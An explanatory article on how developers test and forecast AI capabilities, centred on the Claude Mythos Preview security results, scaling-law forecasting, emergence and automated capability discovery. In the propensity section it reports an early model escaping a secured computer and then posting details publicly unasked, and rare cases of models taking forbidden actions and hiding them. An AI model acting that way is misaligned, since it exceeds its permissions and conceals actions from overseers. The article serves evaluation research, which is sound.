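# Evaluating AI capabilities before their uses are known

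## How models acquire capabilities nobody specified

A capability evaluation tests what an AI system can do, as distinct from how it usually behaves. Developers run these tests to decide whether to release a model, to whom, and with what safeguards. Governments and independent research groups also run their own. Testers can work out what to check in single-purpose software from its purpose, but large language models have no single purpose. They learn from an enormous range of text and then from practice on many kinds of task, and they acquire capabilities before anyone has decided what to use them for. Developers have to look for those capabilities afterwards.

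### Claude Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic, the American company behind the Claude models, announced a model called Claude Mythos Preview and said it would not offer the model to the general public, mostly because of the model's skill at computer security. Mythos Preview is a general-purpose model, good at programming, reasoning and research work, and it turned out to be extremely good at security too. It could find flaws in software that experts had missed for years and turn them into exploits, which are programs that use a flaw to make software do something it should not.

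Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview, the document of test results that accompanies its release, describes signs during training that the model's general capabilities would be very high. The company was worried enough to hold a 24-hour review of the model's behaviour before letting staff use it widely, which it had never done before. An early version went into internal use on 24 February. OODA Loop's *How Anthropic Learned Mythos Was Too Dangerous for the Wild* reports that Nicholas Carlini, a researcher whom Anthropic pays to find out what harm its models could do, was probing the model that month.

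Mythos Preview scored close to full marks on most of Anthropic's existing security tests, so they could no longer measure much, and the testers moved to real software. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes the method. The testers put a program and its source code on a machine with no internet connection, gave the model a paragraph that amounted to a request to find a security vulnerability, and let it work. Another copy of the model then judged whether each reported flaw was real and worth attention, and human professionals checked the most serious ones before anyone wrote to the software's maintainers. The model cannot have memorised previously unknown flaws from its training data, which is a further advantage of using them as test material. Anthropic counted thousands of serious flaws within weeks, the oldest 27 years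 old. Most of that count rests on the model's own severity ratings, though human reviewers of 198 reports agreed exactly with the rating in 89% of cases.

Mythos Preview's most striking improvement over the previous model, Claude Opus 4.6, was in a test on the Firefox web browser. Opus 4.6 had found a set of flaws, since patched, in one version of Firefox, and turned them into working exploits twice in several hundred attempts. When Carlini and colleagues repeated the experiment with Mythos Preview, it produced 181 working exploits, though Anthropic notes that almost all of them used the same two flaws. Across two versions of the test, one of which left out those two flaws, Mythos Preview exploited four distinct flaws, while Opus 4.6 exploited only one, and unreliably. The improvement was much smaller on CyberGym, a benchmark of 1,507 tasks in which a model has to reproduce a known flaw from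 a description, where the score rose from 0.67 to 0.83.

Outside testers also found a jump in capability. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) built a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which it estimates would take a person 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the attack, succeeding in three of ten attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6. The network had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so AISI declined to say whether the model could attack a well-defended one. *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), a review of the public evidence by the research group Epoch AI, puts the model about seven months ahead of the earlier trend at building exploits. Epoch AI is less sure that the model is ahead at finding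 flaws, because companies were spending far more on the search by then and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with the same money.

Anthropic gave the model to defenders only. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) names eleven outside partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and mentions more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) later reported that the testers had worried most about the model's ability to carry an attack through from a flaw to a finished result. Anthropic says that its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's standing rules for dangerous capabilities, did not require it to restrict access. In June it released a newer model in two forms that share the same weights, the internal numbers set by training. According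 to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), Claude Fable 5 is open to everyone but has filters on security and biology requests, while Claude Mythos 5 lacks the relevant filters and is available only to a small number of trusted partners.

### How training produces unplanned skill

Carlini and colleagues write that Anthropic did not explicitly train Mythos Preview to have these capabilities, which they attribute to general improvements in code, reasoning and autonomy. Knowing what each stage of training adjusts helps explain how that could happen.

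Pretraining comes first and uses the most data. The model takes in a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token, a token being a word or a piece of one. The training procedure then changes the weights to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. It minimises the average of −log p(next token | preceding tokens) over the whole body of text. This objective doesn't specify any particular skill, such as translation or programming, but the text includes translations, bug reports and worked sums, and a model that has picked up how these work predicts them better. Training therefore favours many skills that nobody named. GPT-3, which OpenAI presented in 2020, was an early demonstration of this. After pretraining alone, it could do new tasks from a few examples in the prompt. A model that has only been pretrained is called a base model.

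Fine-tuning continues the training of an existing model on a smaller, chosen set of examples, such as questions paired with good answers. Developers choose the behaviour in these examples, but they do not specify what the model will do elsewhere. Examples that teach a base model to follow instructions about cookery also make it more likely to follow instructions about chemistry, so whatever chemistry it absorbed in pretraining becomes usable. The goal of fine-tuning may also concern conduct rather than skills. For example, Anthropic describes the goal of this later training for Mythos Preview as an assistant whose behaviour fits the values in the company's published constitution for Claude.

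In reinforcement learning (RL), the model attempts a task, a grader scores the attempts, and training shifts the weights towards whatever scored well. For a programming task, the grader may be just a set of automatic checks on the finished program. Since the score depends on the result, the model can learn any method that produces it, including methods the developer never considered. Open-ended RL applies this process to a large or self-extending set of tasks, aiming to build general skill. A model that practises on thousands of programming projects gets better at reading unfamiliar code, guessing the cause of a bug, running the code to check the guess, and continuing after a failure. Security research requires much the same skills. Carlini and colleagues say that the improvements that made their own model better at patching vulnerabilities also made it better at exploiting them.

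*Thoughts On Claude Mythos* (2026), an essay published four days after the announcement, offers a different account of Mythos Preview. It guesses that Anthropic ran RL directly on security tasks, though its author admits to having no inside information. The argument is still reasonable. Larger pretraining runs tend to bring broad and fairly modest gains, while a spike in one area usually means that someone built practice tasks for it, and Mythos Preview's gains were far larger in security than in most other areas. Security also suits RL unusually well, because checking that an attack worked is much easier than devising one. On this view, ordinary programming skill still mattered, because without it the model would never have succeeded often enough to learn from its successes.

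The essay does not address the flat statement by Carlini and colleagues that no explicit training took place, and outsiders cannot inspect the training data to check. A later model offers better evidence. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5 in July 2026 and says in *Introducing Claude Opus 5* that it intentionally avoided training the model on security tasks, as it had with its predecessor, Opus 4.8. Opus 5 was still better at these tasks than Opus 4.8. On a test of finding and exploiting flaws in open-source software without hints, Opus 5 scored above zero on 79.4% of targets and Opus 4.8 on 38.5%, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5. In 250 trials on the Firefox task, Opus 5 produced 131 full exploits, up from 22.

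This comparison also relies on the company's account of its training. "Not deliberately trained" doesn't mean the model never saw security material, since any broad collection of text and code contains plenty. With those caveats, the comparison is good evidence that general improvement can greatly strengthen a specialised skill. But Mythos 5 managed 221 exploits in the same 250 trials, although the two models were almost equally good at finding flaws, and general improvement may or may not explain the gap in exploits. If the essay is right about Mythos Preview, Opus 5 is the better example of a capability nobody specified. Anthropic also experimented with selectively reducing security skills while training Opus 4.7, released in April 2026, which makes most sense if such skills tend to come with general progress.

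### Capability, propensity and what a tester can see

"The model can do it" may mean several things. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) give two useful definitions in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, for which they trained models to perform well only when the prompt contains a password. A model *exhibits* a capability if it produces high-quality responses across a representative set of inputs for the task. It *possesses* the capability if it exhibits it under some reasonable prompt, meaning one that doesn't effectively provide the skill itself. Their example is translating single words from French to English. A tester may fairly ask the model to imitate a professional translator, but if the tester puts a French–English dictionary into the prompt, a good score shows only that the model can look words up.

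Under this definition, it is much easier to prove that a model has a capability than that it lacks one. A tester can prove that a capability is present by finding one reasonable prompt that works, but proving its absence would require ruling out every reasonable prompt, which even a hundred failed attempts would not do. Greenblatt and colleagues call a capability hidden from a particular party when a working prompt exists but that party does not know it. The same capability can therefore be hidden from an auditor and obvious to a user who happened on the right wording.

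Their notion of possession leaves out skills that only further training would bring out. This omission matters if outsiders can get the weights, because they can then fine-tune the model themselves. A more useful definition of a capability is anything a model can do on a kind of task under some reasonable set-up, which includes the wording of the prompt, the tools and the time allowed. A *latent* capability is one that the model does not show by default but that a suitable prompt or a little fine-tuning brings out. It is *hidden* from any tester who does not know which prompt or fine-tuning would work. *Elicitation* is any procedure meant to bring out a model's best performance.

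An odd result from the Firefox test suggests that a model can have a skill and fail to show it. Claude Sonnet 4.6, another earlier model, did better after the testers removed the two most promising flaws from the set. After reading a few transcripts, Anthropic suspects that the model had correctly picked those two as the best candidates and worked on them without succeeding. Without them, it explored the remaining flaws more deeply and got further. If that is right, Sonnet 4.6 had the same skill in both versions, and an evaluator who ran only the original would have underestimated it.

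*Propensity* is how often a model behaves in a given way by default. One incident in the Mythos Preview tests provides evidence about both capability and propensity. A simulated user told an early version to try to get out of a secured computer and send a message to the researcher in charge. It succeeded, which is evidence of capability because the user had asked it to do this. It then posted details of what it had done on several obscure public websites, which nobody had asked for. This bears on propensity, though a single incident cannot give a rate. Anthropic does give a rate for a different behaviour. In fewer than 0.001% of interactions during internal testing, early versions took actions they appeared to recognise as forbidden and then tried to conceal them.

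A capable model can be dangerous even if its propensity to misbehave is low. Anthropic judged Mythos Preview the best-behaved model it had released and also the one that probably posed the greatest risk from misbehaviour, because a rare bad action by a very capable model can do more damage, and because people give such a model harder work with less supervision. Evaluators should also test propensity and capability differently, disturbing the model's ordinary conditions as little as possible when they measure propensity and pushing for the best result a fair set-up allows when they measure capability.

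### Testing a model that has no stated purpose

Most product testing starts from an intended use. For example, the maker of a program that reads chest X-rays for signs of pneumonia states which images it accepts and what error rate it must stay under. The tester collects such images, with doctors' diagnoses, and counts the program's mistakes. A failure means the program does not do its job. Testers don't check whether it can also write computer viruses, because nothing in its training could have taught it to.

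A general-purpose model comes with no statement of its intended use, so its developer has to decide what to test, how hard to try to draw out a capability, and what to conclude when the model fails a test.

Deciding what to test in Mythos Preview was fairly easy, because Anthropic had tracked security skill in earlier models and employed people who knew what to look for. A jump in that skill was therefore unlikely to go unnoticed. If a model gains a skill that nobody has listed as a danger, there is no benchmark to measure it and no specialist looking for it.

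The number of attempts affects what testers find, because a rare success still counts. The testers ran Mythos Preview about a thousand times on OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security, for under $20,000 in total. The run that found the most critical flaw cost less than $50, but Carlini and colleagues point out that nobody could have known in advance which run that would be. A team that stopped after fifty runs might well have reported that the model found nothing critical. Similarly, in AISI's simulated attacks, the model was still making progress when it reached the limit of 100 million tokens per attempt.

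When a model fails a test, it may lack the skill, or the set-up may have been wrong, the budget too small or the version under test unfinished. AISI's first evaluation included a simulated attack on an industrial control system, which Mythos Preview could not complete. AISI warned against reading much into this, because the model had got stuck in the ordinary office-computing part and had not been properly tested on the industrial part. By July, AISI reported in a statement that Anthropic reproduces that Mythos Preview had completed the same exercise in three of ten attempts. Epoch AI attributes those successes to the version that partners received in April, which was much stronger than an early checkpoint (a copy saved during training) that some outside groups had tested.

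## Predicting untested capabilities from tested ones

A thorough test needs specialists, computing time and often many attempts, so a developer can't run every task on every model. Developers can infer the missing results from the ones they have to the extent that scores are correlated. For language models they mostly are, and a model that beats another at school mathematics usually beats it at programming and general knowledge too. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) cites two earlier measurements of this pattern. Ilić found that a single factor explains 85% of the variation in scores on two public leaderboards, and Burnell and colleagues extracted three factors that explain 82% on another collection of tests. If so few factors account for most of the differences between models, knowing where a model falls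 on them may be enough to predict its score on a task it has never attempted.

### Observational scaling laws

A scaling law is a formula that relates a model's performance to the resources spent on training it, chiefly the amount of computation, or compute. The best-established ones concern loss, the prediction error that pretraining minimises. Within a family of models, which share a training recipe and differ mainly in size, they take the form

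log(error) ≈ β · log(compute) + α

so each doubling of compute cuts the error by a constant proportion. The constants β and α differ between families, and a family usually contains only three to five models, too few to pin down a complicated curve. Ruan and colleagues got round this by pooling models that other people had already trained.

Ruan and colleagues first built a table with 77 base models from 21 families as rows and eight standard benchmarks as columns. The benchmarks covered general knowledge, common sense, mathematics, programming, truthfulness and performance in several languages. They then applied principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sums of the columns that best capture how the rows differ. The first component was roughly an average of all eight scores and accounted for nearly 80% of the variance. Two more components brought the total to about 97%, so each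 model could be described by three numbers instead of eight. Ruan and colleagues interpret the second component as reasoning and the third as programming, based on the benchmarks with the most weight in each.

Within each family, the first of these numbers rose in an almost straight line with the logarithm of training compute. Families differed in how much capability they got for their compute, but they shared the same three dimensions, so models from different developers could go on one curve. The last step ties the three numbers to a new task:

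accuracy ≈ σ(β₁S₁ + β₂S₂ + β₃S₃ + α), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x))

Here S₁, S₂ and S₃ are the model's three numbers, and σ is the sigmoid, an S-shaped curve. The curve is nearly flat while models are too weak for the task, then rises steeply, and flattens again near a perfect score. Ruan and colleagues estimate the weights and the constant from models that have been tested on the task, then use the curve to predict the scores of models that haven't.

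To check the method, they fitted the curve to weaker models and used it to predict how stronger ones would perform. By default, the weaker group was the 47 models trained with no more compute than Llama 2 7B, a small open model from Meta, which left 30 to predict. They chose four tasks with a reputation for unpredictability: unscrambling words, answering questions in Persian, three-digit subtraction and two-digit multiplication. For the two arithmetic tasks, they lowered the compute cutoff to a quarter of that level because too many of the weaker models were already close to perfect. The root mean squared error was about 6 to 11 percentage points, compared with 11 to 35 when training compute was the predictor.

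Researchers can tune a method until it fits the held-out models, so Ruan and colleagues published their fitted formulas in May 2024 and tested them that September on 20 models released in the meantime. The formulas predicted the new models' performance well, even though one of them, Llama 3.1 405B, was far larger than any model used for fitting. Ruan and colleagues also predicted GPT-4's scores on two benchmarks of agents (models that take actions over many rounds) using only models that scored much lower. Programming skill had the largest weight in both forecasts, which fits the suspicion that Mythos Preview's security skill grew out of its skill with code.

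The method can forecast a stronger model's performance only on a task that weaker models have already tried, a limit that matters a great deal for dangerous capabilities. A few of those weaker models must also do slightly better than chance, or there is nothing to fit the curve to. Ruan and colleagues mostly used simple prompting, without fine-tuning or heavy computation at run time. AISI runs its simulated attacks under very different conditions, allowing 100 million tokens per attempt.

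Benchmark answers may also have leaked into training data. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) describes a related problem in which developers train on material aimed at a benchmark. This can make scores look more predictable, and it makes comparisons between older and newer models misleading. Another weakness was the assumption that models within a family turn compute into capability at the same rate. *A Latent Variable Framework for Scaling Laws in Large Language Models* (2025) includes differences between families and correlations between benchmarks in its statistical model.

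### Rating tasks by what they demand

To predict how a model will do on a task that no model has tried, a forecaster must describe the task itself. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) provides 18 rubrics for doing so. Eleven cover cognitive abilities such as logical reasoning and attention, and five cover areas of knowledge. The last two cover how unusual a question is and how much work it bundles together, which can make it harder without requiring more ability. Each rubric rates a question from 0 to 5 or above. For example, a puzzle about where Sally will look for a marble that Anne moved while Sally was away may rate 4 for understanding other minds and 0 for quantitative reasoning. After checking that a language model's ratings agreed with people's, Zhou and colleagues had it rate 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks.

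They then ran 15 models on these questions and gave each model a profile of 18 ability scores, one per scale. The score is the demand level at which the model succeeds half the time, so a model with an ability of 4 still fails about half the questions at level 4. In a simplified case with four scales, a model with abilities (1, 2, 4, 2) should fail a task with demands (0, 4, 1, 0), and the profile also shows why, since the model's second ability is 2 and the task requires 4. Unlike Ruan's components, the profile depends only on the model's own answers, so adding other models to the comparison doesn't change it.

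Zhou and colleagues trained a small statistical classifier for each model to predict the probability that the model will answer a question correctly. The classifier uses the question's 18 ratings, plus a rating of how hard the answer is to guess. They measured its quality with AUROC, the chance that it gives a higher probability to a randomly chosen success than to a randomly chosen failure. Random guessing scores 0.5 and perfect discrimination scores 1.

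The classifier's AUROC averaged 0.84 on questions like those it had trained on, 0.81 when Zhou and colleagues withheld whole tasks from training, and 0.75 when they withheld whole benchmarks. The gap between predicted and actual success rates stayed small, growing from about one percentage point to four. A language model fine-tuned to make the same predictions from the text of the question matched the classifier on familiar material but did worse on new tasks, and it took 300 hours to train, compared with four seconds for the classifier. Microsoft's *ADeLe*, a plain account of the method released with its publication in *Nature*, gives an accuracy of about 88% for models such as GPT-4o. That figure looks like the AUROC of 0.88 that Zhou and colleagues found for GPT-4o on familiar material, but an AUROC of 0.88 doesn't mean that 88% of predictions were right.

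Most of the decline on new benchmarks came from reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Their AUROC fell by 0.05 to 0.11, compared with 0.01 to 0.06 for the other models. Zhou and colleagues suspect that the questions were too easy for reasoning models, so the classifier saw too few failures to learn from. The best models succeeded fairly often even at level 5. The study also had few benchmarks that involve acting in an environment. These limitations matter because a developer worried about dangerous capabilities most needs forecasts for strong models on unfamiliar, difficult tasks that involve acting.

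The ratings have a second use, which may be more dependable. They show that a benchmark's name is a poor guide to what it measures, so inferring a capability from the name can be a mistake. A civil service examination that its designers present as a test of logical reasoning also requires considerable competence in most of the other dimensions. Several tests of reasoning about time cover such a narrow range of difficulty that they barely distinguish one model from another.

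### The dispute over sudden jumps

Forecasters can extrapolate from smaller models to larger ones only if performance follows a predictable curve. Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) collected cases in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* where it seemed not to. They call an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones don't, so nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller ones. For example, smaller versions of GPT-3 could hardly do three-digit addition, but the version with 13 billion parameters (adjustable weights) did far better than chance.

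One example is Word in Context, a test of whether a model understands what a word means in a given sentence. Even the largest version of GPT-3 did no better than chance. Its developers suspected that the model's design was the cause and suggested training a different kind of model. Google later trained PaLM, which has the same general design, with about eight times as much compute as GPT-3. PaLM beat chance, so the design had not been the cause of GPT-3's failure.

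*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) argues that most such jumps come from how researchers score answers. If a task has ten steps that must all go right, and each succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of completing the task is p¹⁰.

| Success per step | Success on the ten-step task |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 80% | 11% |
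| 90% | 35% |
| 99% | 90% |

Raising the success rate per step from 90% to 99% is enough to turn a model that usually fails at the whole task into one that usually succeeds. Testing can also miss a real ability. If testers give the 50% model in the first row of the table a hundred attempts, they have about a 90% chance of seeing no successes, and may well report that the ability is absent.

Schaeffer and colleagues tested this account on GPT-3's arithmetic. When they replaced all-or-nothing scoring with a count of wrong digits, the same outputs showed steady improvement with model size. When they kept the strict scoring but added many more test questions, even the smallest models scored above zero. They also found that over 92% of the emergent abilities earlier researchers had identified in BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks, appeared under just two scoring rules, exact match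 and multiple choice. Ruan and colleagues add that a steep but smooth curve will look like a sudden jump when only five models are spread over a huge range of sizes.

Some jumps in performance remain even under scoring that gives partial credit. Wei and colleagues considered scoring as an explanation for emergence but thought it incomplete, because emergence also appears in classification tasks, which have no intermediate steps to credit. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) helps explain why multiple-choice scores are hard to predict. The probability that a model assigns to the right answer rises predictably with compute, but the model picks the option with the highest probability, so its score also depends on the probabilities it assigns to the wrong options. If the right answer goes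 from 0.2 to 0.3 while a wrong one goes from 0.1 to 0.4, the model now gets the question wrong even though it assigns the right answer a higher probability than before.

Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues found that on one science benchmark, the probability a model assigned to the right answer tracked compute closely for about 90% of questions. When they measured that probability relative to the other options, the share fell to 40%. Switching to the Brier score, a continuous measure that a 2023 paper had recommended, didn't restore the close relationship. A later survey, *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), likewise finds that continuous scores smooth some jumps and leave others. In some cases, repeated training runs that differ only in their random starting point fall into two separate groups.

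The two sides are partly addressing different questions. Schaeffer and colleagues show that many of a model's underlying abilities grow gradually, but an evaluator cares about outcomes, and an exploit either works or doesn't. Gradual growth helps the evaluator only if someone measures the intermediate steps before models start to complete the whole task. The table is still the most useful result of the dispute because it shows the value of measuring how far each model gets on a long task that every model fails.

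### Forecasting a jump by fine-tuning weaker models

Sometimes there are no steps to measure and every existing model scores at chance. *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (Snell, Wallace and colleagues, 2024) presents a method for these cases. Fine-tuning on a task makes performance jump above chance in weaker models than it otherwise would, and more fine-tuning data shifts the jump to even weaker models. Researchers can track how the jump shifts as they reduce the data, then estimate how capable a model would need to be to make the jump without fine-tuning.

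They describe the jump with a bent line:

score = A · max(E − L, 0) + B

L is the model's pretraining loss, which falls as models improve, and B is the score from guessing. While L is above E the line is flat, and once L drops below E the score climbs with slope A. E is therefore the point to predict. Snell and colleagues fine-tuned checkpoints of an open model with 3 billion parameters on varying amounts of data D, and fitted a curve for how E depends on D:

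E(D) = k · (log D)^α + C

Then they set D to the small number of examples in an ordinary prompt and calculated E, the predicted loss at which the jump would occur. They checked this prediction against versions of the model with 7 and 13 billion parameters, which they had not used in the fit. On all four benchmarks, the predicted loss was within 0.1 of the loss at which the jump actually occurred.

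This gives rather little warning. Snell and colleagues withheld more and more of the better checkpoints to find how far ahead a forecast would still succeed. They could forecast across about a fourfold increase in compute for a test of general knowledge and one of school mathematics, and about a twofold increase for tests of common sense and grammar. PaLM succeeded at Word in Context with eight times GPT-3's compute. Snell and colleagues compare their result with OpenAI's for GPT-4. OpenAI predicted performance across a thousandfold increase in compute, but only on tasks that smaller models could already do to some extent.

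They also tried a hard programming benchmark that Meta's largest Llama 2 model, with 70 billion parameters, almost always failed. They predicted that the jump would come at about 325 billion parameters, with a range of 250 to 500 billion. Meta never released a Llama 2 of that size, so the prediction has not been tested. It is unclear how well the approach carries over to agents, which have to combine many skills, or to models that differ in more than their size and amount of training data. The approach also requires someone to have already picked the task and collected examples of it. *Hinted Scaling Laws* (2026) follows a similar idea without the fine-tuning. It gives small models hints so that they score above zero, then uses the pattern across hint levels to predict how the largest models will do without hints.

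### How often the trends hold

Successful forecasts on a few well-chosen tasks don't show how well forecasts would work on tasks picked for other reasons. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found that only 18 (39%) followed a simple, predictable trend as pretraining loss fell. On the rest, scores got worse with scale, rose and fell, varied erratically, showed no trend or jumped suddenly.

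The trends also depended on how the experiments were set up. On one test of common sense, scores improved smoothly in one laboratory's set-up but went up and down in another's, although both had trained models on the same text. The set-ups differed in details such as the question format and the number of answer choices. Changing the text used to measure the loss could also reverse which training data appeared better.

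The 39% from Lourie and colleagues measures how often one simple type of curve fits the data, not how often forecasts come true. Some of the tasks that failed would fit an S-shaped curve, and better methods may also improve the predictions. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) trains a neural network, instead of choosing a formula, to predict a model's later accuracy from its earlier results. Across 66 tasks, its average error was 1.99 percentage points, compared with 3.56 for S-shaped curves, and it also worked on kinds of model and task that it hadn't seen before. Both average errors are fairly low, but a low average can still include a few large misses, and a developer looking for dangerous capabilities is mainly worried about the few tasks on which a model does far better than expected.

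### Whether the Mythos jump was foreseeable

Mythos Preview's exploits were this kind of surprise. General indices gave some warning that the model would be unusual. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks into one score, and Anthropic tracks its own models with a version that includes internal tests. Their scores had risen along a nearly straight line for years, but Mythos Preview scored well above it. Progress had become between 1.9 and 4.3 times as fast, depending on which earlier model is taken as the turning point. But the index showed this only after testers had run the model, and anyone who had extended the line beforehand would have expected a weaker one.

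The index is more useful during training. If a checkpoint scores far above the line, specialised skills have probably improved too, and a developer has reason to test them before staff start using the model. The developer can't tell from the index which skills have improved most.

Epoch AI combined about fifteen security benchmarks, most of which measure exploit development, into one index. On this index, Mythos Preview was an estimated seven months ahead of trend, though the 90% interval is wide, at 3 to 13 months. On the earlier trend, a model this good at exploits would have been expected around November 2026 instead of April. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was also ahead of trend, by about three months.

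The analysis dates from June, two months after the announcement, and relies on tests that were not available in April. Mythos Preview scored close to the maximum on older benchmarks such as CyberGym, where Epoch AI suspects that vague task descriptions make a perfect score unattainable. The large gaps appeared on newer, harder benchmarks, including ExploitBench and ExploitGym. ExploitBench also gives credit for partial progress, with 16 steps between a known flaw in a browser component and complete control over what code the component runs. If it had existed a year earlier, evaluators could have tracked models' progress through those steps.

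On AISI's simulated company network, Mythos Preview got six steps further than Opus 4.6 on average, and it sometimes finished the attack, which no earlier model had done. The improvement therefore looks more abrupt when measured by completed attacks than by average steps. The effect shown in the ten-step table may also explain part of the leap in Firefox exploits, since building an exploit requires getting a long series of things right. *Thoughts On Claude Mythos* suggests that Anthropic may have trained the model on security tasks. That would be a simpler explanation, and no forecast from general ability could have accounted for it.

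Vulnerability discovery, or finding unknown flaws, is harder to judge. Epoch AI found no public benchmark for it on which models still had room to improve, so it turned to the number of serious flaws recorded by 21 notable organisations. That number was 142% above the 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. In those months, Anthropic was also giving its partners up to $100 million in free use of Mythos Preview, so the organisations were searching much harder than before. Earlier models had already been good at this work. The maintainers of curl, a heavily inspected program for transferring data, had used several AI tools on it before Mythos Preview, which found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms.

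Epoch AI concludes that Mythos Preview's advantage in finding flaws probably comes from raising fewer false alarms and better judging which flaws are serious. Skill at exploits helps, because a working exploit proves that a flaw is real. In an internal Anthropic test, models had to find flaws in open-source software and make it crash. Mythos Preview succeeded 76.7% of the time, compared with 61.5% for Opus 4.8, which suggests a moderate gain.

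Two computer security skills advanced by quite different amounts. The same was true of Opus 5 and Mythos 5, which were almost level at finding flaws but far apart on Firefox exploits. A forecaster who had only the flaw-finding scores would have expected the two models to score about the same on exploits.

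## Searching for capabilities nobody has listed

All these forecasts start from a task that someone has already chosen. A developer who wants to know what else a new model can do could write a longer list of tasks, but the list soon becomes too long to test because skills combine. There are 75,287,520 ways to choose five skills from a list of 100. Setting each combination in one of 100 topics gives about 7.5 billion tasks, and testing a model on all of them at one task per second would take nearly 240 years.

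### Combinations of skills

*Skill-Mix* (Yu, Kaur and colleagues, 2023) builds a test on this arithmetic. It uses 101 language skills that Wikipedia covers, such as metaphor and the red herring, and 100 fairly rare topics, such as sewing and duelling. The test draws k skills and one topic at random, and the model must write a passage of at most k − 1 sentences that stays on the topic and uses all k skills. This is hard for people too. With four skills, the researchers themselves needed more than seven minutes per question on average.

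A grading model gave one point for each skill and one each for staying on topic, making sense and keeping to the length. With GPT-4 as the grader and the best of three attempts counted, GPT-4 got full marks on 94% of two-skill combinations, 52% of four-skill combinations and 36% of five-skill combinations. Most other models of the time were already failing at three skills. In a stricter version, Yu and colleagues left out the most common skills and gave no credit for a skill if the answer named it. GPT-4's success rate fell to 12% with five skills and 8% with six.

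GPT-4 could in principle have copied these answers from its training text, so Yu and colleagues estimated how many of the combinations that text could contain. Suppose an average skill appears in a fraction p_s of sentences, an average topic in a fraction p_t, and the text has L sentences. If skills occur independently of one another, then

share of combinations in the text ≤ p_s^k · p_t · L

They put p_s at 0.0144 or less, p_t at 0.0022 or less and L at 50 billion or less. The share is then at most 7% for five skills and 0.1% for six. GPT-4 succeeded on 12% of the five-skill combinations, so even if it had seen and succeeded on every combination in the text, about 40% of its successes would still be new. With six skills, nearly all of its successes would be new.

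Yu and colleagues make a slightly weaker claim, that more than a third of the five-skill successes were new. They checked the independence assumption only for pairs of skills, and they took their frequencies from an open collection of text rather than GPT-4's training data. GPT-4 also graded its own work, and the study found signs that models give higher grades to related models. Still, the result strongly suggests that a model can combine skills in ways that were not in its training data. A developer who has tested each skill separately could therefore still be surprised by what the model does when it combines them.

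Testing a few hundred random combinations is enough to estimate a model's average success across all of them, but the average is a poor guide to any particular combination. A random sample is also unlikely to include the few combinations that matter for safety, so testers need some way to choose which ones to test.

### Letting a model write the tests

Lu, Hu and Clune (2025), in *Automated Capability Discovery via Foundation Model Self-Exploration*, leave that choice to a language model. One model, the scientist, invents tasks for another, the subject, which may be a copy of the same model. The search starts from an archive of trivial tasks, such as repeating a greeting, and then loops through four steps:

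1. The scientist reads a random selection from the archive and proposes a new family of tasks. It writes the family as a short program, with specific questions, instructions for the subject and a scoring method. If a question has a single right answer, the program checks it automatically. Otherwise GPT-4o acts as judge.
2. The scientist looks for errors in its program, checks how easily the subject solves the tasks, and adjusts the difficulty.
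3. The software finds the most similar tasks in the archive, and the scientist discards its proposal unless it is interestingly different from them.
4. The subject attempts the tasks several times. The archive records consistent success as a capability and consistent failure as a failure mode.

When the loop ends, the software groups the tasks into clusters, and the scientist writes a report on the surprising successes and failures in each.

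Over 5,000 rounds with GPT-4o as both scientist and subject, the search produced 1,330 tasks in 25 clusters, ranging from word puzzles to legal interpretation, at about $0.10 per task. GPT-4o solved a 17-clue logic puzzle that Lu and colleagues could not find online but got a sequence of three arithmetic operations wrong. With Llama3-8B, a much smaller model from Meta, as the subject, the search produced 1,395 tasks.

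Lu and colleagues asked people to check the GPT-4o results, and the reviewers considered 92.2% of the tasks clear and valid. Their verdicts on the answers matched the automated ones with an F1 score of 0.86, where 1 means perfect agreement. F1 combines the share of automated passes that people accepted with the share of people's passes that the automated scoring also passed. The automated scoring passed slightly too many answers, and agreement dropped on the tasks that people rated very difficult. This drop matters because a new capability is most likely to show up on difficult tasks.

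One of the successes that Lu and colleagues highlight looks like a grading mistake. GPT-4o had to identify a solid from descriptions of its front, side and top views. It answered that the solid was a square pyramid, which Lu and colleagues present as surprisingly good spatial reasoning. But the front and side views both have a triangle on top of a four-sided shape, which suggests a block with a pyramid on it. Read literally, the two views also imply different heights.

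The results also depend heavily on the scientist. When Claude Sonnet 3.5 replaced GPT-4o in that role, with GPT-4o still the subject, the same number of rounds produced 2,873 tasks in 46 clusters. The number of tasks therefore doesn't measure how much GPT-4o can do. Repeated runs with the same scientist gave similar collections, which is good for reproducibility but means that another run with that scientist probably won't reveal what it tends to miss. Lu and colleagues recommend using several different scientists.

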